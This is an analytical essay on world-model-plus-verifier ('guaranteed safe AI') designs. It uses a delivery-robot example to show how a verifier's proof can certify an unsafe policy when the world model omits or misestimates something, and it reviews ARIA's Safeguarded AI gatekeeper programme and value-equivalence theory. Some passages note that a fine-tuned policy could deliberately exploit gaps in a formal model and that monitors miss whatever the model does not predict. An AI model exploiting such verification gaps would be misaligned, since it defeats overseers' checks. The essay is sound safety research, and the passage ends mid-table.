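# World-model-plus-verifier safety designs and the assumption of a goal-neutral world model

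## How a world model and a verifier are meant to make an AI system safe

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that rely on proof as well as testing. Developers write a mathematical description of the world in which an AI system will act and state formally which outcomes they accept. A separate program then proves that the system's behaviour will lead only to those outcomes, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it will not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They credit Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model of 2023 with the idea of splitting a safe AI system into parts that specify the task, solve it and check the solution. Such designs are also called "open agency". They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round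 its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Suppose a developer gets a proof that a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, is safe inside a world model. What must be true of the model for the policy to be safe in the real world too?

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long had to ask how well their models match the real system. Katoen (2007), in *Lecture #1 of Model Checking*, told his students that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) applies this point to advanced AI, noting that a mathematical proof always holds inside a model. It gives two main ways to narrow the gap between model and reality: designers can make the model more realistic, or they can build the physical system with enough safety margin that it keeps behaving roughly as modelled.

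A toy example in Platzer's (2019) *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions. The paper surveys proof methods for computer-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. The claim that a ball released at height H never rises above H is false in general, because the ball could start with an upward push. Platzer makes the claim provable by assuming that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and, to keep the algebra short, that no bounce loses energy. The theorem then applies only to balls that meet these assumptions. For real machines, Platzer therefore pairs the proof with a runtime monitor, a small program, itself proved correct, that compares the running system with the model.

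### A delivery robot and the vocabulary of the check

A delivery robot carries parcels across an office building and can take either of two routes. Route A earns it a reward of 10 and route B a reward of 9. The robot blocks a fire exit with probability 0.2 on route A and never on route B. The company that runs the robot bases the reward only on deliveries, so blocking the exit doesn't change it.

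A state is a description of the situation at one moment. This example has three: the robot at the depot, the parcel delivered with the exit clear, and the parcel delivered with the exit blocked. An action is something the system can do in a state, here taking route A or route B. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, the transition probability from the depot to a blocked exit by route A is 0.2. Reward is the number that scores each step for the task. The value function gives the total future reward expected from each state under a given policy. At the depot, it is 10 under the policy "always A" and 9 under "always B".

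A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for choosing actions under uncertainty, consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. Some textbooks also include a reward in the definition. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward out and adds it only for questions that involve it. So one can formally describe how the world responds to actions without mentioning anyone's goal.

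Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use "world model" loosely, for models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions along with observations. A verifier needs something narrower, a hand-built or learned description that predicts what follows from each action. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It may return several distributions because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The model's ontology is the set of states and distinctions that it can represent. The robot's ontology has three states and cannot represent a half-blocked exit or the number of people in the building.

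A safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's terms, of which outcomes are acceptable. The robot's specification allows at most a 0.05 probability that the exit is blocked. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a specification generally differs from a reward function, because it can impose conditions on the order of events, or on what would have happened otherwise, that rewards typically cannot express. They also explain that without a world model, a proof can only cover the system's inputs and outputs, such as which corridor the robot enters when it receives a given order. A proof about what then happens to the fire exit needs a model that connects the system's outputs to outcomes in the world.

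The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how well a policy meets the specification, relative to the world model. It issues this proof or bound as a certificate that others can check.

### The check with a correct model

Suppose the model correctly gives the probability of a blocked exit as 0.2 for route A and 0 for route B, and let *p* be the share of runs in which the robot takes route A. The overall probability of a blocked exit is then 0.2*p*, and the expected reward is 10*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + *p*. The specification requires 0.2*p* to be at most 0.05, so *p* can be at most 0.25.

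| Policy | Probability of a blocked exit | Expected reward | Result at the limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 10 | Fails |
| A in a quarter of runs | 0.05 | 9.25 | Passes, exactly on the limit |
| Always B | 0 | 9 | Passes |

A robot that learns from reward alone will settle on "always A", because route A gives more reward and the exit doesn't reduce it. The verifier rejects that policy. Among the policies that pass, the one with the highest reward takes route A in a quarter of runs and exactly meets the verifier's limit. If the modellers were less certain and gave a range of 0.15 to 0.25 for route A, the verifier would have to use the worst figure, 0.25. The same policy would then score 0.0625 and fail, and the robot could take route A in at most a fifth of its runs.

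A verifier is itself a program, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that it can go wrong through ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, or faults in other people's libraries. They therefore want certificates that a much simpler program can recheck. Their certificate for an upper bound on the chance of reaching a bad state assigns a number to every state, with 1 for the bad state. For each other state, the checker confirms that the number is at least as large as the average of the next states' numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities. If every state passes, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that each state's number is an upper bound on the chance of reaching the bad state from there.

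For the policy that takes route A in a quarter of runs, the certificate assigns 1 to the blocked exit, 0 to the clear exit and 0.05 to the depot. The checker multiplies 0.25 by 0.2 by 1 and adds nothing for the runs that end with the exit clear. The result is 0.05, which matches the depot's number, so the checker accepts. For "always B", the depot's number can be 0. For "always A", no depot number below 0.20 passes the test, so nobody can forge a certificate with a lower number.

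But the checker takes the 0.2 from the model, and its arithmetic would be just as valid if the robot in the actual building blocked the exit half the time. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that AI agents write, distinguishes three gaps. An evaluation gap exists when the check accepts something that breaks the stated requirements inside the model. A sound proof closes that gap, but not the requirement gap, between what people wrote down and what they wanted, or the model gap, between the model and the place where the system runs. In one of the paper's examples of a model gap, a proof that stored data will survive a crash assumes that the storage device writes data out in a way the actual device does not. The paper argues that nobody can in general certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap is closed in an open and changing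 world.

That argument applies to all models, good and bad, so a developer can't use it to decide what to require of a particular one. The robot's model must include the fire exit, and its probabilities for whatever the checked policy does must be right or err on the side of caution.

### Goal neutrality in content, accuracy and purpose

A building manager could write the robot's model by hand. For systems that deal with human users, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues think that this may be impossible and that machine learning will have to supply the model. Researchers are still pursuing learned models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn world models open to formal analysis, and cites work on learning them with a measurable error. However, a learned model depends on a training objective and a body of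 data, which people choose, usually with a task in mind.

A goal-neutral world model is one that no particular objective has shaped. The assumption that a world model is goal-neutral can seem natural, because the model describes how the world works, while the policy and the specification deal with what anyone wants from it. If the assumption holds, the same model should be able to check any policy against any specification. The safety proposals rarely state this assumption explicitly.

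A robotics tutorial comes closer to stating the assumption of a goal-neutral world model. Oh (2026) writes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that world models decouple the dynamics of the environment from task-specific objectives, so a developer can redefine the goal and reuse the model without relearning the dynamics. But Oh also explains that many modern world models compress what they observe into compact states that keep "task-relevant structure" and discard irrelevant details. If this means relevant to the task the model was trained on, the model may have discarded details that a new goal requires, which would make it harder to reuse.

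"Goal-neutral" can mean three things, and a world model can be neutral in any one sense without the others. It is neutral in content if it omits nothing merely because it was irrelevant to an objective. It is neutral in accuracy if its errors do not depend on which policy is being checked. It is neutral in purpose if no part of its development selected its outputs for their effects on the world.

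First, a world model may lack content that the safety specification needs. If the company trains a model to predict only the robot's reward, and blocking the fire exit doesn't change that reward, the model can predict perfectly without representing the exit. Its predictions are equally good for every policy, and nobody chose them for their effects, but the fire-exit specification can't be written in the model's terms.

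A model can include everything relevant and still be inaccurate. Suppose the model includes the exit, but all its data come from a robot that almost always took route B. Its estimate for route B will be right, but its estimate for route A will rest on a handful of trips and could be well below 0.2. The error will then affect exactly those policies that use route A. A good average score on the company's records would not reveal it, and Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. Similarly, in laboratory work reported in *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on pushing a block does badly when the task is to avoid the block, although the physics is the same.

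Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why the world model's accuracy matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, then a policy proved to meet its specification in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 0.90. The bound is sensible, but ε has to hold for the steps that the checked policy takes, so an estimate made on one route can't be used for a policy that takes another.

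The world model's errors may also favour a policy. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of robot systems that predict and act at once, separates predicting the world, where the aim is fidelity, from choosing actions, where the aim is reward. It warns that optimising the two jointly may lead the model to generate over-optimistic states, which its policy then exploits.

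A failure of purpose alone is harder to picture, because the model has to be complete and accurate. Suppose the building's caretakers read the model's forecasts. If the forecast for route A is 0.2, they leave the corridor as it is, and the robot blocks the exit in one run out of five. If the forecast is 0.4, they stop trying to keep the corridor clear and stack crates there, which leaves the robot less room, and it blocks the exit in two runs out of five, so either forecast comes true. Now suppose the company tries several versions of the model and keeps the one followed by the highest profits. That is the version that forecasts 0.4, because the crates save on storage. It contains the exit and is right about both routes, but it is in use because of its forecast's effect on the building. A certificate based on 0.4 would be correct but would not cover the harm, which was caused by the forecast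 rather than the robot's policy.

Neutrality of purpose is related to "goal agnosticism". An online *FAQ* on goal agnosticism reserves the term for systems that cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the external world, which is a claim about the finished system. Neutrality of purpose concerns how the outputs came to be selected. In the case of the caretakers' building, the model need not prefer anything, because the company does all the selecting by keeping profitable versions.

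### Adequacy for one specification

For a single specification, a verifier needs a model that is adequate, meaning that it represents, accurately enough, everything the specification refers to. The model does not have to be goal-neutral. The correct three-state model of the robot is adequate for the fire-exit limit, but its content is not neutral. It leaves out noise, battery wear and the people in the corridors because whoever wrote it cared about the exit, and these omissions do not weaken the certificate.

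Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly ask for an adequate world model, which need not be "complete". The right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. Krentsel and colleagues likewise say that models have to leave things out and that this is not a flaw in itself, but it becomes a problem when the missing item determines whether people would accept the system's behaviour. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a related idea, the "safety-relevant" model, which accounts for the real system's safe behaviours most of the time. If a model lacks this property, the verification result may have no bearing on whether the system is safe.

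Adequacy is a weaker requirement than neutrality because it covers only what one specification mentions, but a neutral model can still be inadequate. A model that makes the same error for every policy is neutral in accuracy, yet a large enough error can make an unsafe policy appear to be within the limit.

A goal-neutral model would be reusable when the rules change. Suppose the building gets a new rule that the robot must not disturb meetings. The three-state model cannot represent meetings, so someone has to build another, whereas a neutral model would already include them. But the more behaviour a model accounts for, the harder it becomes to verify anything about it, as *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* describes. For a robot with two routes and a fire exit, a narrow model that someone rebuilds when the rules change looks like the better choice.

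The broader the specification, the more the world model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so a robust formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. Adequacy for this one specification therefore already requires much of what neutrality in content would require. A developer who trains the model before the specification is settled cannot aim at adequacy, and has to hope that the training objective has not discarded anything the specification turns out to need.

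## What the published proposals ask of the world model

A developer can aim at an adequate model only once someone has settled the specification, but in the best-known designs people write the specification in the world model's terms, so at least a draft of the model has to come first. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, contributed to all of these designs. He sketched one in a 2022 online post and turned it into a publicly funded British research programme in 2024. That year he and sixteen co-authors also wrote the paper that named guaranteed safe AI. The designs differ in who builds the model and in whether the planner, which searches for a good policy, uses the same model as the verifier.

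### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad's 2022 post, proposes using a powerful AI system to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which badly built AI could cause a catastrophe. The system should do this without adding catastrophic risks of its own. It would have three parts. One learns a world model from scientific data and finds out what people want, another uses both to plan, and a third acts in real time.

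The plan depends on the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that developers can train a "purely descriptive/predictive" model that covers enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. People must also be able to understand the model as well as they understand existing science. Because the model has to cover "enough" to end that period, the hypothesis requires a model that is adequate for a very large task, although "purely descriptive" sounds like a requirement for goal neutrality.

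In davidad's proposal, AI services called modellers write the world model. They propose descriptions of real-world data, borrow from human ideas, and gradually build a formal ontology, while people review the results much as programmers review each other's code. Other services, called elicitors, help people express their wishes in the model's formal language. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, and some elicitors look for ones that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of.

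Both searches can find only events that the model can represent. If the delivery robot's model has no fire exit, no elicitor can produce a case in which the robot blocks one. A human reviewer might still notice that the exit is missing from the model, so the design relies on reviewers to catch omissions.

The planner and the verifier share the model, and davidad's proposal makes this formal world model the planner's only source of information. The planner can't deliberately exploit a fact it doesn't have, but it can still do harm by accident. If the model contains no exit, the planner picks route A and the verifier, using the same model, finds nothing wrong. A verifier with a separately built model might have caught the problem.

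He expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems reasonable if the model fails to predict its data or nobody can find a proof. But a fire exit missing from the model causes neither problem, so people might not notice the omission before deployment.

### ARIA's first thesis

In March 2024 davidad (David Dalrymple) added a note that the post had been largely superseded by his programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits.

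Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day, would work with experts in the field to build the gatekeeper's world model, drawing on scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings, charts and measurements of the system at work. Teams of people would then have to audit the model, because every certificate depends on it. Dalrymple says explicitly that the model comes first, because a proof needs a specification, and a specification of physical safety needs a model of the surroundings.

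This time he asks for a model of the "task-relevant aspects of the real world". He also wants the programme's models to cover every causal pathway by which a particular deployment may cause harm. The aspects relevant to the task can differ from those relevant to harm, as the example of the robot and the fire exit shows. One of his sample specifications limits the chance that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. To check this, the verifier needs a model that also predicts what happens when the AI does nothing.

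Dalrymple's programme would develop a "meta-ontology", a common language in which people can describe many kinds of system, join the descriptions together and patch them later. Dalrymple prefers this to fixing the ontology in advance, because the world is too complex for any list of its contents. Differential equations are one such language, and they can describe a pendulum or an epidemic equally well. This is a sensible response to the problem of content, because it makes omissions easier to repair. But only the language is neutral, since someone still chooses what to describe in it, and an omission such as a missing fire exit remains until somebody notices it.

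The policy, too, would be a fine-tuned frontier model. The verifier can help train it by ruling out unsafe actions or supplying examples of failure. But the policy also keeps what it learned before fine-tuning, so it may have information that the formal model lacks. Unlike the Open Agency Architecture's planner, it could then deliberately exploit a gap in the formal model.

In a footnote, Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters. In a model of crime, for example, both these parameters and the model's overall structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. He therefore wants early applications to be free of such bias or to come with a plan for dealing with it. He comes close to admitting that a transparent model need not be neutral.

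### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system:

- The specification expresses which risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it is a conservative over-approximation, which means that it allows everything the real system might do and some things it would not, so that errors fall on the safe side.

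The criterion for the world model is demanding, but the model only has to cover what is "relevant to the specification". Under the proposal, it needn't predict arbitrary properties of the world, and the predictions it does make needn't be precise. It should also represent its own uncertainty and the limits within which it applies, but it doesn't have to be goal-neutral to meet any of these requirements.

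In the formal version of the definition, a specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The fire-exit rule therefore returns a number for every world model, including one that has no exit. Somebody has to choose the number for that case, and a careless choice would let the robot pass. The criterion about relevant effects prevents this, provided that someone checks the model against it.

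The definition doesn't specify how developers produce the policy, so the planner may use the verifier's model, a different one or none at all. It also doesn't specify whether the model or the safety specifications come first. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model detailed enough to express "the safety specifications we are interested in", which assumes that people already know which ones those are. In practice, a developer will probably have to alternate between revising the model and revising the specifications.

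### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if developers managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against particular human-made models |
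| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple's programme aimed at levels 2 to 4. A training objective can influence the result at most of the levels, though in different ways.

With no world model (level 0), whatever the AI system knows about the world comes from its own training, and nobody can examine it separately. Developers can run a black-box simulator (level 1) and look at its predictions, but its training objective determines how much each mistake counts. Suppose they train it to predict the robot's camera images and score it by the average error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fire exit fills one pixel in a thousand, getting the exit completely wrong adds at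 most 0.001 to the simulator's error. The simulator may therefore be useless for the fire-exit rule, even though its developers wanted only good predictions.

At level 2, a learning system proposes causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability. A language model could write these as programs, and would bring the effects of its own training with it. Alternatively, a neural network could learn to sample theories according to how probable the data make them, as in Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal. This looks more neutral, but a simple calculation shows that it needn't be complete. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory *T* given data *D* is

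P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × P(*T*),

where P(*T*) is the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. Suppose one theory of the building includes the fire exit and another leaves it out, and the data are the company's delivery records. Both theories predict the records equally well, so P(*D* | *T*) is the same for both and the records can't change the odds between them. Suppose also that the learner favours simple theories and halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of length. If the exit takes ten bits to describe, the theory without it starts out 1,024 times as probable and stays that way, however many deliveries the company records.

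Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a test for this level, in which developers check whether the system gives enough credence to particular models that people have made, for example in the scientific literature. The test could expose the gap, but only if somebody thought to try a model with an exit. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back. That would make a model easier to audit, but it is itself an objective, and it counts against anything that people find hard to put into words.

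Experts who audit a model (level 3) will probably find a false statement more easily than a missing one. A logistics expert might not think to ask where the exits are, as a fire officer would. People who build models by hand can also leave things out. Engineers and scientists have built such models for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions. But the builders have their own purposes, which affect what they include. Someone who models an epidemic to forecast infections has little reason to include electricity demand, even though a lockdown changes it. Dalrymple cites this effect as a reason to make models from different fields work together, so that one team's model can supply what another team left out.

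A sound abstraction (level 4) groups many detailed physical states into one simplified state and must allow every change that the physical laws allow. A proof of soundness would largely resolve concerns about accuracy, because any errors would be conservative for every policy. It wouldn't ensure that the model has the necessary content, since a sound abstraction may still treat "exit blocked" and "exit clear" as the same state. A developer would easily notice this when trying to write the fire-exit rule, because the model would have no terms for it. The bigger obstacle is the computing needed to produce and verify such models, which the paper describes as immense.

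Level 5 has no world model for an objective to shape, but few useful claims hold in every possible world. "The robot's program never orders a turn into corridor A" might hold in all of them, but "The exit stays clear" fails in any world where a caretaker blocks the exit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a developer might treat sensors at this level but could not treat social phenomena so rigorously. They allow one system to mix levels.

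One suggestion treats people separately, because their behaviour is especially hard to model both accurately and understandably. The model can list ways people might behave, without assigning probabilities, and the policy must then be safe under all of them. The model therefore doesn't need to learn how people usually behave, which avoids any distortion from that learning. However, fewer policies will pass as the list grows.

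### When the specification changes after the model is built

An adequate model is enough when the specification is settled and refers to a short list of things. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates a program from one programming language into another. The new program must do the same as the old one and not contain certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can and can't do. A reviewer can check whether each term in the specification appears in the model.

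A short specification can still need a huge model, as the rule against harmful chatbot advice does. In a comment under davidad's post, a reader illustrates the plan with a policy that puts two almost identical strawberries on a plate and "has no other high-level effect". The extra condition covers everything else the policy might do to the world.

The specification may also change after the model is built. Collective deliberation can lead to new rules, and Dalrymple planned tools for writing new specifications when the old ones fall short. Suppose the delivery company's building gets a rule against pushing past people in crowded corridors. The three-state model can't represent crowds, so the modellers add them. They then find that the 0.2 probability of a blocked exit on route A was an average. The corridor is crowded a third of the time, and the probability is 0.4 then and 0.1 the rest of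 the time.

A robot that takes route A in a random quarter of its runs still blocks the exit with probability 0.05 and still passes. If it takes route A equally often but only when the corridor is crowded, the probability rises to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, twice the limit. The old certificate was correct only for robots whose choice of route was unrelated to crowding, and nobody could have stated that condition in the old model.

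Davidad partly foresaw this. He expected that people would have to "rebase" their stated preferences whenever the model changed, using a programmer's term for reapplying earlier work to a new version. A new preference may also require a new model. A team that extends the model and rechecks the old certificates each time needs to assume only that the model is adequate, while a team that keeps the model and changes only the specification assumes that the model is neutral in content.

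Something similar can happen when the specification stays the same and the policy changes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and verification methods exist, each new AI system will be much cheaper to check, which they count as a benefit of their approach. If the saving includes reusing the world model, the model must be accurate enough for whatever the new system does, including things that no earlier system did. That requirement comes close to neutrality in accuracy. They also say that developers should assume conditions will shift, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

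### Whether anyone can build an adequate model

Critics doubt that much of the world can be modelled even adequately. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be hard to get data about starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees in the real world. He points out that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

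Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the modelling some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown and that the modellers would also need quantum chemistry. His objection seems to apply to screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, one of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues list, because the world model for this use has to relate molecular structure to disease. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

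Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a general version of the objection, that the world may be too complex for a sufficiently accurate model. They replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, in which case the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. They disagree with Dickson about physics, since they consider the best current theories completely accurate in some domains, but his point about starting conditions still stands.

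They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans with high reliability, and that if AI can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

An AI system's success at its own goals is weak evidence that anyone can build a model suited to checking it, because a planner needs accurate knowledge only of what its plan depends on. A burglar can reliably open one kind of safe without knowing how the alarm affects the neighbours' sleep. A safety certificate has to cover every relevant way things could go wrong, including side effects that the planner has no reason to track.

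Their last reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. This is an advantage over testing alone, because outsiders can challenge assumptions they can read. But what the model leaves out is harder to challenge than what it contains. The same limit applies to the monitoring Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, in which a backup system takes over if observations contradict the model. If the model makes no predictions about the fire exit, a blocked exit doesn't contradict it, so the backup system doesn't take over.

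Dalrymple's programme dealt with feasibility partly by choosing suitable applications. He wanted early demonstrations in areas that scientists already understand well and can measure in detail, and where small differences in starting conditions don't greatly change the outcome. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. This answers much of Dickson's criticism for those areas, but it leaves the harder ones for later.

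### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The first thesis included a machine-learning track, in which a single organisation would adapt frontier models to write world models, prove safety guarantees and train policies. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had dropped the track shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the track was meant to develop to arrive soon without it. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

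The programme turned to its tools for writing models and checking proofs, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. The first demonstration Dalrymple had in mind was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, giving two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. Timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need, as AI gets better at attacking computer systems, and an unusually good chance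 to extend what formal methods can do.

ARIA ended the machine-learning track before its main phase, for reasons unrelated to the quality of learned world models. The track therefore never tested whether AI systems could write models of a power grid or a clinical trial that experts would accept as adequate. ARIA based the decision on a forecast of what general AI systems would soon be able to do. Even if the forecast is right, a system that is good at writing formal models may still leave out something the specification depends on.

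Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices, so the move to cybersecurity is not an admission that models of the physical world had failed. For fields such as climate and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that the programme may have to verify that models are consistent instead of correct. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model of a building can still leave out the fire exit.

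Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof no matter which AI system wrote it, but it can't reject a model for leaving something out unless someone has stated what the model should contain.

Software is a good place to start because people designed the machines that the model has to describe. Ammann cites the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a model of software can leave out the hardware it runs on, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Ammann's targets for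 when the tools mature include code verified against models of the hardware.

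## What a model trained for one objective can leave out

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by collecting rewards. Because a world model of limited size can't represent everything, some researchers train it to represent only what affects those rewards. The mathematics behind this practice shows which distinctions such a model can lose, and how a verifier can therefore certify a dangerous policy as safe even when its proof is correct.

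### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers should distinguish between two models only if the difference matters for how they will use them. Their definition relies on the Bellman operator, a standard rule for updating an estimate of future reward. Let *v* be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the operator replaces the number at state *s* with

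T<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)].

The action *a* comes from the policy, and the reward *r* and next state *s*′ come from the model. E is the average over possible actions and next states, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Applying the operator repeatedly from any starting *v* leads to the policy's value function.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets, even if the models differ in other ways.

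For the delivery robot under the policy "always A", the update at the depot is

10 + γ[0.8*v*(clear) + 0.2*v*(blocked)].

The robot earns nothing after delivery, so its value function is 0 in both of the later states and the update is 10. The update would still be 10 if the model set the probability of a blocked exit to 0 or 1, so all these models are value equivalent for the robot's value function. For a second function that is 1 when the exit is blocked and 0 otherwise, the update is 10 + 0.2γ. Among models with the correct rewards, only those with the correct probability of 0.2 produce this update.

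Developers have a good reason to use value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues compared it with maximum likelihood, which fits a model to the observed transitions without regard to its later use. They limited the models' capacity and tested both methods on small tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the limits were tight. *VPFlow* (2026) builds on the idea by allowing a model's predicted state to differ from the real one as long as the value function scores both the same. Under that rule, the robot's model could predict a clear exit when the exit is blocked, because the robot's value function scores the two the same.

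### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the real environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that with every policy and every function included, only the true model remains. If the developer's range of models doesn't include the true one, none remains.

If the numbers of states and actions are finite, developers need only as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are states. The robot's model needs two policies, "always A" and "always B", and three functions. A model with a million states would need a million functions.

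The functions have to be independent because a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no new constraint. A policy that takes route A in a fraction *p* of runs has the value 9 + *p* at the depot and 0 after delivery, so the value functions of all the robot's policies are multiples of one another. Even if a developer added every one of them, the model could still fail to distinguish a blocked exit from a clear one. To make the model distinguish them, the developer needs a function that the delivery task never produces.

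### Proper value equivalence

In later work, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, use only value functions. If one applies the Bellman operator often enough, every starting function leads to the value function, so the developer only has to choose the policies. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

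ṽ<sub>π</sub> = v<sub>π</sub> for every policy π in the set,

where the tilde marks the model's version.

This set of models generally doesn't shrink to the true model, even if the developer includes every policy. Grimm and colleagues show that if each state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and value depends only on *x*, the model may give *y* any dynamics. Their example of *y* is the background of an image. For the robot, *x* is whether the parcel has arrived and *y* is whether the exit is blocked. In one model the exit could always stay clear, and in another route B could block it every time, but both would predict every reward correctly.

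They also prove that if a model is proper value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Such a model is sufficient for optimal planning, even though it may be wrong about everything unrelated to reward. But "optimal" here means highest expected reward, so the robot's optimal policy is "always A", which blocks the exit in a fifth of its runs. The theorem therefore does not justify using the same model in a verifier that checks a different objective.

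The same paper links the theory to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games using a learned model. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training also reduces the model's error in proper value equivalence. In practice it doesn't remove that error, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model is less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that collected its data.

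### A detector attached to a merged state

A reward-trained model of the robot could have only two states, "depot" and "delivered", with the clear and blocked exits merged into the second. That model would be adequate for planning deliveries, but Yu warns that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

The developer then tries to write the fire-exit rule and finds that the model has no term for "blocked". A natural fix is to attach a detector, a small program trained to read from the model's state whether the exit is blocked. Researchers already define safety on a model's internal states in this way. *When World Models Lie* (2026), for example, uses a function that scores each internal state and counts a negative score as a failure.

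Suppose that route A made up 10 per cent of the training runs. The detector gets the same input, "delivered", after every run, so the best it can do is report the overall share of runs that ended with a blocked exit:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02.

In the model, every policy leads to "delivered" with certainty. The verifier therefore certifies the same probability for every policy.

| Policy | Certified probability of a blocked exit | True probability | Verifier's result at the limit of 0.05 | Correct result |
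|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.02 | 0.20 | Passes | Fails |
| A in half of runs | 0.02 | 0.10 | Passes | Fails |
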